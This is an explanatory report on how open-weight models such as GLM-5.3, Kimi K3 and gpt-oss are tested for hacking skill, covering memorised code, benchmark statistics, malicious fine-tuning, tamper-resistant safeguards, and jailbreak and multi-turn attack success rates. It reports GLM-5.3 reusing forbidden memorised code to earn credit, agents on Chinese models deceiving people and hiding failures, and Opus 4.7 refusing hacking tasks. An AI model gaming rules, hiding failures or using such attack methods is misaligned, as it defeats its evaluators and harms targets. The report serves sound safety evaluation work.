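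In October 2026, the contractor Irregular reported direct evidence that GLM-5.3 uses code it has memorised. Its researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A model that has memorised the original program can compare it with the altered version and identify what has changed, even though no website would describe the inserted flaws.

Irregular used an AI agent to help review the transcripts. According to Pogorelec, remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, while in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The model might still have succeeded in some of those runs without it.

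Nobody had told the model not to use its memory in that experiment, so the 80% figure is not a rate of cheating. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model breaks the rules of a task to get the result that earns credit. Pogorelec reports these repeated violations but gives no percentage.

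A model that remembers the original program can more easily find a flaw that a tester has just inserted. Memory helps much less with an undiscovered flaw that has been in the program for years, because the remembered copy contains the same flaw. The test may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find undiscovered flaws in established software. Memory could be more useful to an attacker looking for mistakes in a recent update.

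Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem does not necessarily make open-weight models look better by comparison. Cutting off internet access does not solve it because the code is already in the weights. Evaluators could use software that has never been public, but writing enough realistic programs would be expensive.

Restricting internet access does help prevent a model from looking up the solution. According to noze, in one of its own tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai allowed connections only to essential sites, such as those for installing tools, to stop the model from cheating.

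Cheating can also begin in training, when a model gets rewards for passing tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used AI agents to grade GLM-5.3's training tasks. Z.ai trusted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected both unfinished work and an untouched task. These checks should catch a grader that passes everything, but not necessarily a model that reaches the right answer in a forbidden way, which Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing.

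More than one model has this problem. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions.

### Several scores on one benchmark

Published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 include 21.4% from CAISI and 24% from the joint British and American assessment two weeks later. Z.ai's figure is 24.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. All three scores are for the same model and the same 41 flaws.

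Chance could account for some of the difference. CAISI's score has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the joint assessment's score has a similar error, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, and the 2.6-point gap is twice that. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a difference in setup, though neither assessment identifies one. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, and small changes of this kind can affect how long a model keeps working or when it submits an exploit.

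The scoring rule makes a much larger difference for GLM-5.3, which scored 52% in the Japanese test when graded by milestones but 17% when graded by complete exploits. The higher figure reflects the model's strength in the early stages of an attack. KrASIA reports that Z.ai acknowledged GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

A test that gives credit only for complete attacks can hide a lot of partial progress and make a model look less capable than it is. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, but it often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in before failing at later steps. Irregular still placed its overall cyber skill in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which did better on the multi-stage scenarios.

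Counting the best of three tries, as CAISI did for GLM-5.3, can also raise a score. If the model had the same 17% chance of a complete exploit on every flaw, three independent tries would raise its expected success rate to 43%. If it always exploited the same seven flaws and no others, extra tries would add nothing. The real effect is probably somewhere between these cases, and evaluators can find out only by running each task several times and publishing the results for each task.

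### What a few attempts can establish

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. The usual way to turn such a result into pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that include at least one success.

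For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of Kimi K3's ten runs. The successful run is missing from 126 of them, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. With one success in ten, the formula simplifies to k/10, which gives 10% for one attempt and 100% for ten.

The 100% means only that the ten completed runs included a success; another ten might not. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p set at 10%, gives 41% for five attempts. It tends to give answers that are too low when p is estimated from only a few runs. The formula with combinations is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single estimate from ten runs can be far off. The true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the true chance of success within five attempts could be from about 1% to 95%.

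Kimi K3 also failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, as UK AISI and CAISI found. To see how much this rules out, suppose that the model has a probability p of success on each flaw. The chance that it fails on all 41 is (1 − p)^41. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

At the one-sided 95% level, 41 failures and no successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. That rate could still be dangerous, because an attacker with 20 independent chances would have a 77% chance of at least one success.

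The 7% limit applies only to targets that resemble those in the test. All 41 flaws are in V8, a heavily studied part of a major browser, and the model received the patch for each one. A neglected program on a small company's server might be much easier to exploit, while a flaw with no patch to study might be harder. The limit also applies only to the scaffold and budget used, and a better scaffold could raise the success rate.

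The same uncertainty affects positive results. GLM-5.3 built seven complete exploits in 41 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 10% to a little over 30%. The model can therefore build such exploits, but 41 attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds.

### Who runs the test

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their results, because a high cyber score can help sell a model to programmers and security teams but can also bring calls for restrictions. Repeating a developer's tests gives the clearest evidence of whether it exaggerated. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are 3.4 and 2.3 points higher than the Japanese institute's, and differences in setup could easily explain that. On this benchmark, there is no sign that Z.ai greatly inflated its results.

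Developers can also choose which results to publish. In July 2026, CAISI noted that Z.ai had not reported any cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai later published the model's ExploitBench score, 24.4%, as the baseline for a successor that more than doubled it. The delay may be innocent, since ExploitBench was only a few months old, but companies have little reason to publicise an unimpressive score.

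Tencent and NSFOCUS were testing their own security systems, so they benefit from a large gap between a model's score in an ordinary scaffold and its score in theirs. Tencent's baseline was Z.ai's published score, which may have come from a run with a different budget. Tencent did guard against one source of inflation by having a reviewer check that each crash appeared to match the assigned flaw.

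A company can also benefit from describing its own model as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because the claim attracts attention and supports a policy of restricted access. Anthropic had found existing public exploit benchmarks too easy for the model, and it later worked with the researchers behind ExploitBench and another new benchmark to measure it. Outside academics therefore took part in the testing, but Anthropic was still involved in measuring its own product.

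Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. CAISI's results give each side some support, because Mythos Preview was well ahead on ExploitBench but not on CTF-Archive. A company could therefore honestly claim that the model was well ahead or that it wasn't, depending on which benchmark the company chose.

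Anthropic's interests are also mixed when it tests a rival. Admitting that a free model builds exploits nearly as well as its own is bad for Anthropic's sales, but it strengthens the company's argument that open release is dangerous. Fasano and colleagues make that argument in the same article, so their measurements should be judged separately from their policy conclusions. CAISI and the Japanese institute, neither of which sells a competing model, also found that GLM-5.3 can build advanced exploits.

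Government testers also have some stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and its charts compare American models with Chinese ones. But its GLM-5.2 assessment gives the compression level, token limits and safeguard settings behind the scores. Because the weights are freely available, a sceptic can rerun the public benchmarks on GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. Doing the same for the closed models in the comparison would require the developers' cooperation, because CAISI tested versions that are not open to the public.

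## Tests on models that have been deliberately retrained

The scores discussed so far come from models whose weights the testers left unchanged. Attackers can retrain a model before using it, so a test of the released version may miss what a retrained version could do a few months later.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called this the key flaw in earlier assessments of open-weight models, which had mostly reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model called gpt-oss, and its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before the release, using a method they named malicious fine-tuning.

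Retraining can also make a model more dangerous without bad intent. A security company might train a model for legitimate work and publish it, and attackers could download the improved version.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI played the attacker by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with its most effective internal training methods. It assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on hacking, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

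A further round of training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe prompts without reducing its general capabilities. The rest of the work aimed to improve its skill in biology and hacking.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 CTF challenges in cryptography, reverse engineering, web attacks and several other fields. The challenges were at high-school or university level, or had no difficulty rating. During training, the model could use a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites that carried solutions and pages containing a challenge's hidden string, so that the model couldn't look up the answers. The team saw no cheating through the browser.

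The team kept a set of professional-level challenges out of the training and used it for the final test. To decide when to stop training, it tested the model on Cybench, another public set of challenges, instead of the professional set. A higher score on the professional set would therefore have been good evidence of a real gain in skill.

The second test used five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. In the medium one, the model had to break into an online shop by moving between several machines and combining several weaknesses.

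The training achieved very little. On the professional challenges, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model from earlier that year. On the ranges, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints.

OpenAI did not test people on these tasks, but it expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges. OpenAI took the model's failures as a strong sign that it lacked skills needed to carry out cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

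These results describe a model from August 2025. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones" once without human help.

### Retrying instead of retraining

The team also tried other ways of training and running gpt-oss, but none would have brought it level with o3. They estimated that, by repetition alone, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

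The estimate comes from a modified version of the usual formula for repeated attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The added exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat much the same failure on a challenge. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. The smaller α is, the less each extra attempt helps.

The effect can be very large. If a single attempt solved 20% of the challenges, seven independent attempts would be enough to pass 75%. For the same model to need 367 attempts, α would have to be about 0.31.

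The figure of 367 is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. They think a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts when working in private, for instance by searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, where someone may notice each failure, needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

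### Why the training added so little

In biology, by contrast, the retraining raised scores substantially. Most of that improvement came from removing refusals and teaching the model to use a web browser, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

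Most of the failures came from general weaknesses and had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, overlooked hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles had not fixed these weaknesses.

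The researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws from real software. Their scaffold was simple, and other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. An attacker could also give the model more knowledge by continuing its pretraining on large amounts of text, which the team did not try.

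The team also did not retrain any rival open-weight model, so in biology it compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals in their ordinary form. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger already available. For a developer deciding whether a release is safe, this errs on the side of caution.

The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they do not show whether it was better or worse than the open-weight models that attackers could already download.

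### METR's review of the method

OpenAI published only an outline of its training method and kept the retrained models private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. It did let outside reviewers comment before the release. One of them, METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later published an account of its review.

OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR first saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and records from a trial of the method on a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table lists eight. OpenAI adopted most of METR's suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six suggestions for further tests.

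METR considers five of the six urgent points settled. In the sixth, it had asked OpenAI to state which results would put a model in the High category. OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing all the evidence. It later added that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The retrained model scored below o3, but readers can't check how close it came to OpenAI's limit.

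METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and says its conclusions did not change. It did not assess whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider anyone richer than the imagined attacker, such as a company that does major retraining and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

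### Large gains on a small budget

Three months before the gpt-oss study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considered an attacker with far fewer resources. This hypothetical attacker had eight hours of compute, costing less than $36, on a single H100, a chip for training and running AI models. The attacker had no help from experts or stronger models, so the agent could learn only from its own attempts.

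Within that budget, the attacker could change the number of attempts, the number of steps in each attempt, the prompt, the model's weights, and how the agent organised its work. Wei and colleagues also distinguish between targets that limit repeated attempts and targets that don't. A live login page may lock an account after several wrong guesses, so an attacker may get only one good try, while someone studying a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. In both cases the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, which makes it easier for an agent to improve without human help.

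The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a held-out set of 36 challenges from a high-school competition, it had a success rate of 58% with one attempt at each. The best strategy within the budget raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. In this strategy, the agent revised its own prompt after each failure, which worked better than plain repetition.

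The gain is real, but part of it comes from measuring success differently. The 58% figure is based on one attempt per challenge, while the improved figure includes any challenge solved in at least one of several attempts. The improved figure is a fair measure only for an attacker who can start again at will.

After training on only 33 of its own successful attempts, the model did better on challenges it had not seen. However, longer training made its solutions more alike, so extra attempts added less. Retraining also used a lot of computing for the improvement it produced, and on a small budget the attacker gained more by changing how the agent worked during the attack.

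OpenAI imagined an attacker with $1 million, nearly 28,000 times the budget of the Princeton-led experiment. At the prices Wei and colleagues paid, that would buy about 220,000 chip-hours, or roughly a tenth of the 2.1 million OpenAI originally needed to train gpt-oss-120b. Yet OpenAI's retraining produced a much smaller gain than the Princeton-led experiment did.

The two results are compatible. Wei and colleagues tested a middling model on high-school puzzles, where it had plenty of easy improvements to make, whereas OpenAI used professional challenges and a model already trained extensively as an agent. The teams also measured different things, since OpenAI was looking for an effect of training and Wei and colleagues counted the benefit of extra attempts.

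The cheaper experiment also gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts, which assumes that the model starts afresh each time. An agent that revised its prompt after each failure might need far fewer, at least against a target that it could reset.

Wei and colleagues say they explored only a small part of what is possible, because a real attacker could add web search, expert advice or more powerful training methods. They recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until scores stop rising, and publish evidence that they reached that point.

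### The same base model, two months later

The strongest evidence that later training can greatly increase hacking skill comes from an ordinary product release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai says in its model card that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training, the stage in which developers train a model on tasks after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai also says that hacking skill developed faster than it expected during this stage, with the largest gains in the later steps of building an exploit.

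GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, and government testers in two countries confirmed a large improvement. Z.ai also reports results on ExploitGym, another test of exploit building. Given six hours per task, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 130.

Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 22, 53 days before it announced GLM-5.3. He considers whether Z.ai might have tuned the model to do well on benchmarks. He notes that many AI companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind, and that Z.ai's scores affect its share price. He still judges the results genuine, but expects the model to be narrower than its best American competitors.

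Z.ai aimed its security training at finding flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at building exploits rose more than the company had intended. Training a model to find flaws, even if only for defence, may also make it better at exploiting them.

GLM-5.3 is evidence against concluding from the gpt-oss study that extra training adds little to a capable model's hacking skill. In July 2026, using GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as an upper limit on what people could do with its weights would have given an estimate that was far too low by the end of the summer.

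Z.ai's result does not show that OpenAI's imagined attacker could have achieved the same with gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 has more than six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and Z.ai had its own training systems and detailed knowledge of how it had built GLM-5.2. Z.ai describes the extra training only as more environments, more diverse tasks and more computing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cost was within a seven-figure budget.

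The GLM result fits OpenAI's explanation for its own failure. If gpt-oss struggled because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, broad practice at long tasks would have been a better remedy than hacking puzzles. Z.ai gave its model a lot of this practice, including realistic software engineering tasks. A test of malicious fine-tuning that trains the model only on security tasks could therefore miss the most effective way to make it better at hacking.

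### Who has to be able to do the retraining

An evaluator might argue that few criminals know how to train a language model, so tests can leave retraining out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give a good reason to reject this. Their framework is a joint work of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. It divides potential misusers into four groups:

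- Ordinary users run the model as it is and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can modify a model with public software and a single server.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have skills, data and computing comparable to the developer's.

Only one capable team has to do the difficult work of retraining a model. If it publishes a version without safeguards, ordinary users can download and run it. A risk estimate based on what typical attackers can afford is too low if a better-funded group is willing to share its model.

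The framework also notes that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, which for now limits the danger mainly to well-resourced groups. The Hugging Face website lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 but only three retrained ones. This is consistent with retraining being harder than compression, though criminals would be unlikely to list their versions there.

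### Floors and ceilings

Suppose that an evaluator tries several ways of modifying a model, all within a budget B, and measures the hacking skill that results from each. Apart from measurement error, the following must hold:

best score among the modifications tried ≤ best score possible within budget B

The left side is a lower bound on the level someone with this budget can reach, because the evaluator has just reached it. Trying more modifications can raise this bound but cannot lower it. The bound can be slightly too high if the evaluator picks the best of many noisy scores, but retesting the winning version on fresh tasks corrects this.

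Experiments alone cannot establish a ceiling, a level that no attacker with this budget could exceed, because an attacker may think of something the evaluator did not try. To establish one, the evaluator also has to assume that attackers are no more skilled than the evaluator, have no better data and will not benefit from new methods.

In August 2025, OpenAI's results were a plausible upper limit on what most criminals could achieve by retraining the model, since few could have matched OpenAI's researchers or training systems. That limit is much less reliable for governments and other AI companies. It also becomes less reliable each year, because the published weights stay available while training methods improve.

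Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, as Tse and colleagues write. Tampering tests, in which evaluators modify the model itself, give a higher and more useful lower bound. They give an upper bound only if the evaluator was at least as good at modifying the model as any attacker will be, so Tse and colleagues claim too much when they write that these tests give "tighter upper bounds".

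Evaluators can make the assumption easier to judge by reporting how the score changes as they spend more. If the score levels off, more spending on the same method will probably not help, but other methods still might. For example, OpenAI's training on hacking puzzles produced almost no improvement, but that result could not show what broader training would do.

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much modification to account for. Wei and colleagues note that SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions that others had retrained with less than a set amount of computing. Under such a law, the score an attacker could reach by retraining the model within that limit would matter more than the released model's score.

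### Safeguards against retraining

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why these defences erode as training continues, defines their goal in terms of an attacker who controls all later training and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still useful. A defence can therefore succeed by keeping the model from complying or by making it lose its abilities when the attacker tries to force compliance.

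Neither approach has worked reliably so far. Casper and colleagues measure durability in training steps, each of which is a small adjustment to the weights. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps or more. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

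Even thousands of retraining steps might not hinder an attacker much. Casper and colleagues estimate that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although retraining the largest models would presumably cost more. It is unclear whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down.

Defences often look stronger in their developers' tests because those tests cover only some of the possible attacks. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), for example, proposes that a developer protect a small but important part of the weights, such as by encrypting it, and leave the rest open for users to train. Its threat model excludes attackers who remove, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this would require far more resources than ordinary retraining. The defence therefore depends on that estimate being right.

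A defence can also seem to work because the tester chose poor settings for the attack. *TamperBench*, a testing system from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore searches for effective settings for each combination of attack and model. It has compared 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. It also measures whether each model is still useful afterwards, because a model that complies but can no longer do the work is little use to an attacker.

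Refusals that survive retraining would be of limited use against hacking, since gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 attempted technical hacking tasks without refusing even with their safeguards in place. To make much difference, a defence would have to stop later training from improving the model's hacking skill, which would probably also hinder programmers and security teams who want to train the model for their own work.

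### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because retraining cannot restore an ability the model never had, so an attacker would have to teach the model that ability from scratch.

The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. Several research teams have removed texts about biological threats before training, which left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and made it harder to add that knowledge later. In one case, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

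Filtering does not always work, even in biology. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way, and found no clear difference in biological skill. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. Half of a dataset may still contain everything a model needs to learn.

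Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge in hacking than in virology. A developer can remove a specialised area of virology and still have a model that writes good software. But good programmers need much of what an attacker needs to know about memory, networks and common programming mistakes in order to avoid those mistakes. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities where attack and defence overlap.

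Filtering out harmless documents is also a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology, where researchers found that filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Programming is closely related to hacking and is one of the main things people want these models for, so a developer that filtered too widely would make its own product worse.

Another weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it has never learned if someone supplies it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant text. A hacking agent nearly always has such material because it can read the target program's source code, and often a published fix.

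GLM-5.3 adds a further difficulty. Part of its hacking skill came from practice, and filtering a collection of texts does nothing to prevent that.

### Developers that have published such tests

Public tests of malicious fine-tuning are still rare. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss covered such tests. Other developers may have run them without saying so.

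The clearest successor is Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released its open-weight model Inkling on July 15, 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists adversarial fine-tuning among the company's tests. The company also gave FAR.AI early access to look for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and other fields. In all the areas they examined, the outside testers found no capabilities that would add meaningfully to the real-world risk from existing open-weight models, and no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

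NVIDIA, which offers Inkling through its own service, adds that the safety tests included versions of the model with suppressed refusals. Testing such versions helps to show what a model can already do, but not how much better at hacking it could become with more training, which was the main question in the cyber half of the gpt-oss study.

In a framework published in November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI say that developers should treat tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, from three months earlier, reports scores for the released model but not for a maliciously retrained version.

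## Tests of refusals, jailbreaks and agent hijacking

Many people who misuse an open-weight model will run it as released, with its trained refusals intact. Evaluators test those refusals by sending the model malicious requests, with and without jailbreaks. They also test agent hijacking, where the model must protect its user by ignoring an outsider's instructions.

Evaluators report the results as three rates:

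- The compliance rate is the share of malicious requests that the model answers when someone simply asks.
- The jailbreak success rate is the share that it answers when the request comes with a jailbreak.
- The hijacking success rate is the share of attempts in which planted text gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task.

A lower score is safer on all three tests, but a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first two and be useless. A low compliance rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

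### Openly malicious requests

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI created a private set of 30 requests about planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses, so CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each request to make it one that a model clearly ought to refuse. The model received each request as a single message, and other AI models graded whether its answer complied fully.

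GLM-5.2 complied fully with only a small share of the 30 requests. The result is imprecise because the sample is small. If a model complied fully with three of the 30, for example, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A partial answer would not count as full compliance, though it might still help an attacker.

The closed models in CAISI's comparison had their system-level safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models relied only on their training. The comparison shows what different users would encounter, but not which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service and warns that safeguard results there could differ.

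### Jailbreaks and useful detail

CAISI then repeated the requests with 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. Even with the most effective jailbreak, GLM-5.2 fully complied with few requests. CAISI judged it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison.

Choosing the best jailbreak for each model is fairer than using the same one for all of them, since a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on another. But it can still understate what a persistent person could get, because that person can try a different jailbreak on each request:

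share of requests that the best single jailbreak unlocks ≤ share that at least one of the 30 unlocks

The best single jailbreak's success rate can be far lower than the share of requests that someone could get answered by trying every jailbreak. If each of 30 jailbreaks worked on a different one of 30 requests, and on no others, the best would have a success rate of 3%, but someone who tried them all would get all 30 answers. Real jailbreaks probably overlap much more, and publishing the result of each jailbreak on each request would show how much.

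A jailbroken model may also give a useless answer. CAISI checked for this by measuring what percentage of the relevant keywords listed for each request appeared in the model's response. The best jailbreak tended to lower this percentage for GLM-5.2. A tester who counted only refusals could therefore mistake a vague answer for a successful attack.

The keyword check does not test whether a detailed answer is correct. It would miss an error that stopped attack code from working, but ExploitBench's grading tool would detect it.

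CAISI's jailbreak test used single messages, but people usually talk to a model over several turns. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared single-message and multi-turn attacks in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the technology company Cisco. They sent 1,024 single messages to each of eight open-weight models. For the conversations, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as an automated attacker that adapted its messages to the replies. It pursued 96 harmful goals with five types of strategy: gradual escalation, splitting a request into parts, role-play, ambiguity and reframing a request after a refusal. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

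The attacks succeeded far more often in conversations:

| Model | Developer | Success with single messages | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.4% | 48.4% |
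| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average rose from 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but by their own figures it ranges from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4.

Part of the increase may come from having more chances. If a single message works 13% of the time, five independent tries would succeed at least once 50% of the time, and ten tries 75% of the time. The average for conversations falls between these figures. This comparison is rough because real attempts at the same goal are not independent. Still, the study doesn't separate the effect of a developing conversation from the effect of repetition. Chang and colleagues propose sending the same messages several times in future work, which would help separate these effects.

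Success rates depended more on the model than on the strategy. Across the five strategies, they ranged from 89% to 95% against Mistral Large 2 and from 36% to 43% against gpt-oss-20b. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models largely to the developers' priorities. Meta, for example, expects the companies that use Llama to add their own protections. Gemma's low rate in conversations may have another cause, since it is a very small model and might have been unable to produce some of what the attacker wanted.

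These percentages mostly concern subjects other than hacking. Only 65 of the 1,024 single messages asked for malicious code, while others concerned misinformation, bias, leaks of private information and similar topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether the attacks made through conversations had succeeded, and Chang and colleagues warn that automated judging can count failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures. Cisco sells protection against these attacks, and the study recommends buying such products.

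The study is still a good reason not to assume that GLM-5.2's resistance to single-message attacks would last through a conversation. Single-message attacks on GLM-4.5-Air, an earlier model from the same developer, had one of the lowest success rates, yet nearly half of the attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded.

Chang and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results can't show that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many different requests) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

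### When attackers and defenders make the same request

GLM-5.2 refused some requests elsewhere, but it never refused during CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, which came from ExploitBench. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a limit of 300 per task, or 3,000 in total. This method can detect a safeguard that intervenes only after the model has begun work.

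Ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional refusals on others. If GLM-5.2 refused 26% of similar tasks, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no refusals in ten. All ten tasks also came from a single benchmark about flaws in V8. But the contrast with the malicious requests is too large to be due to chance.

The difference in wording is a likely explanation. A security team may build an exploit to confirm that a fix works or to persuade a software company that a flaw is serious. A criminal can use the same exploit against anyone who has not installed the fix. Both may ask for help in the same words, and a model given only those words must either help both or refuse both.

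CAISI's 30 requests therefore tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse a person who declared a harmful purpose. An attacker has no reason to declare one and does not need a jailbreak to leave it out, because what remains is a request that a professional might make.

Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. Their joint assessment covered a wider range of tasks than the GLM-5.2 result, because it included an attack on a simulated company network as well as exploit building. However, the assessment tested capability, and the institutes did not publish how often Kimi K3 complied with openly malicious requests. It might refuse those as often as GLM-5.2 does.

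SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compared GLM-5.2 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

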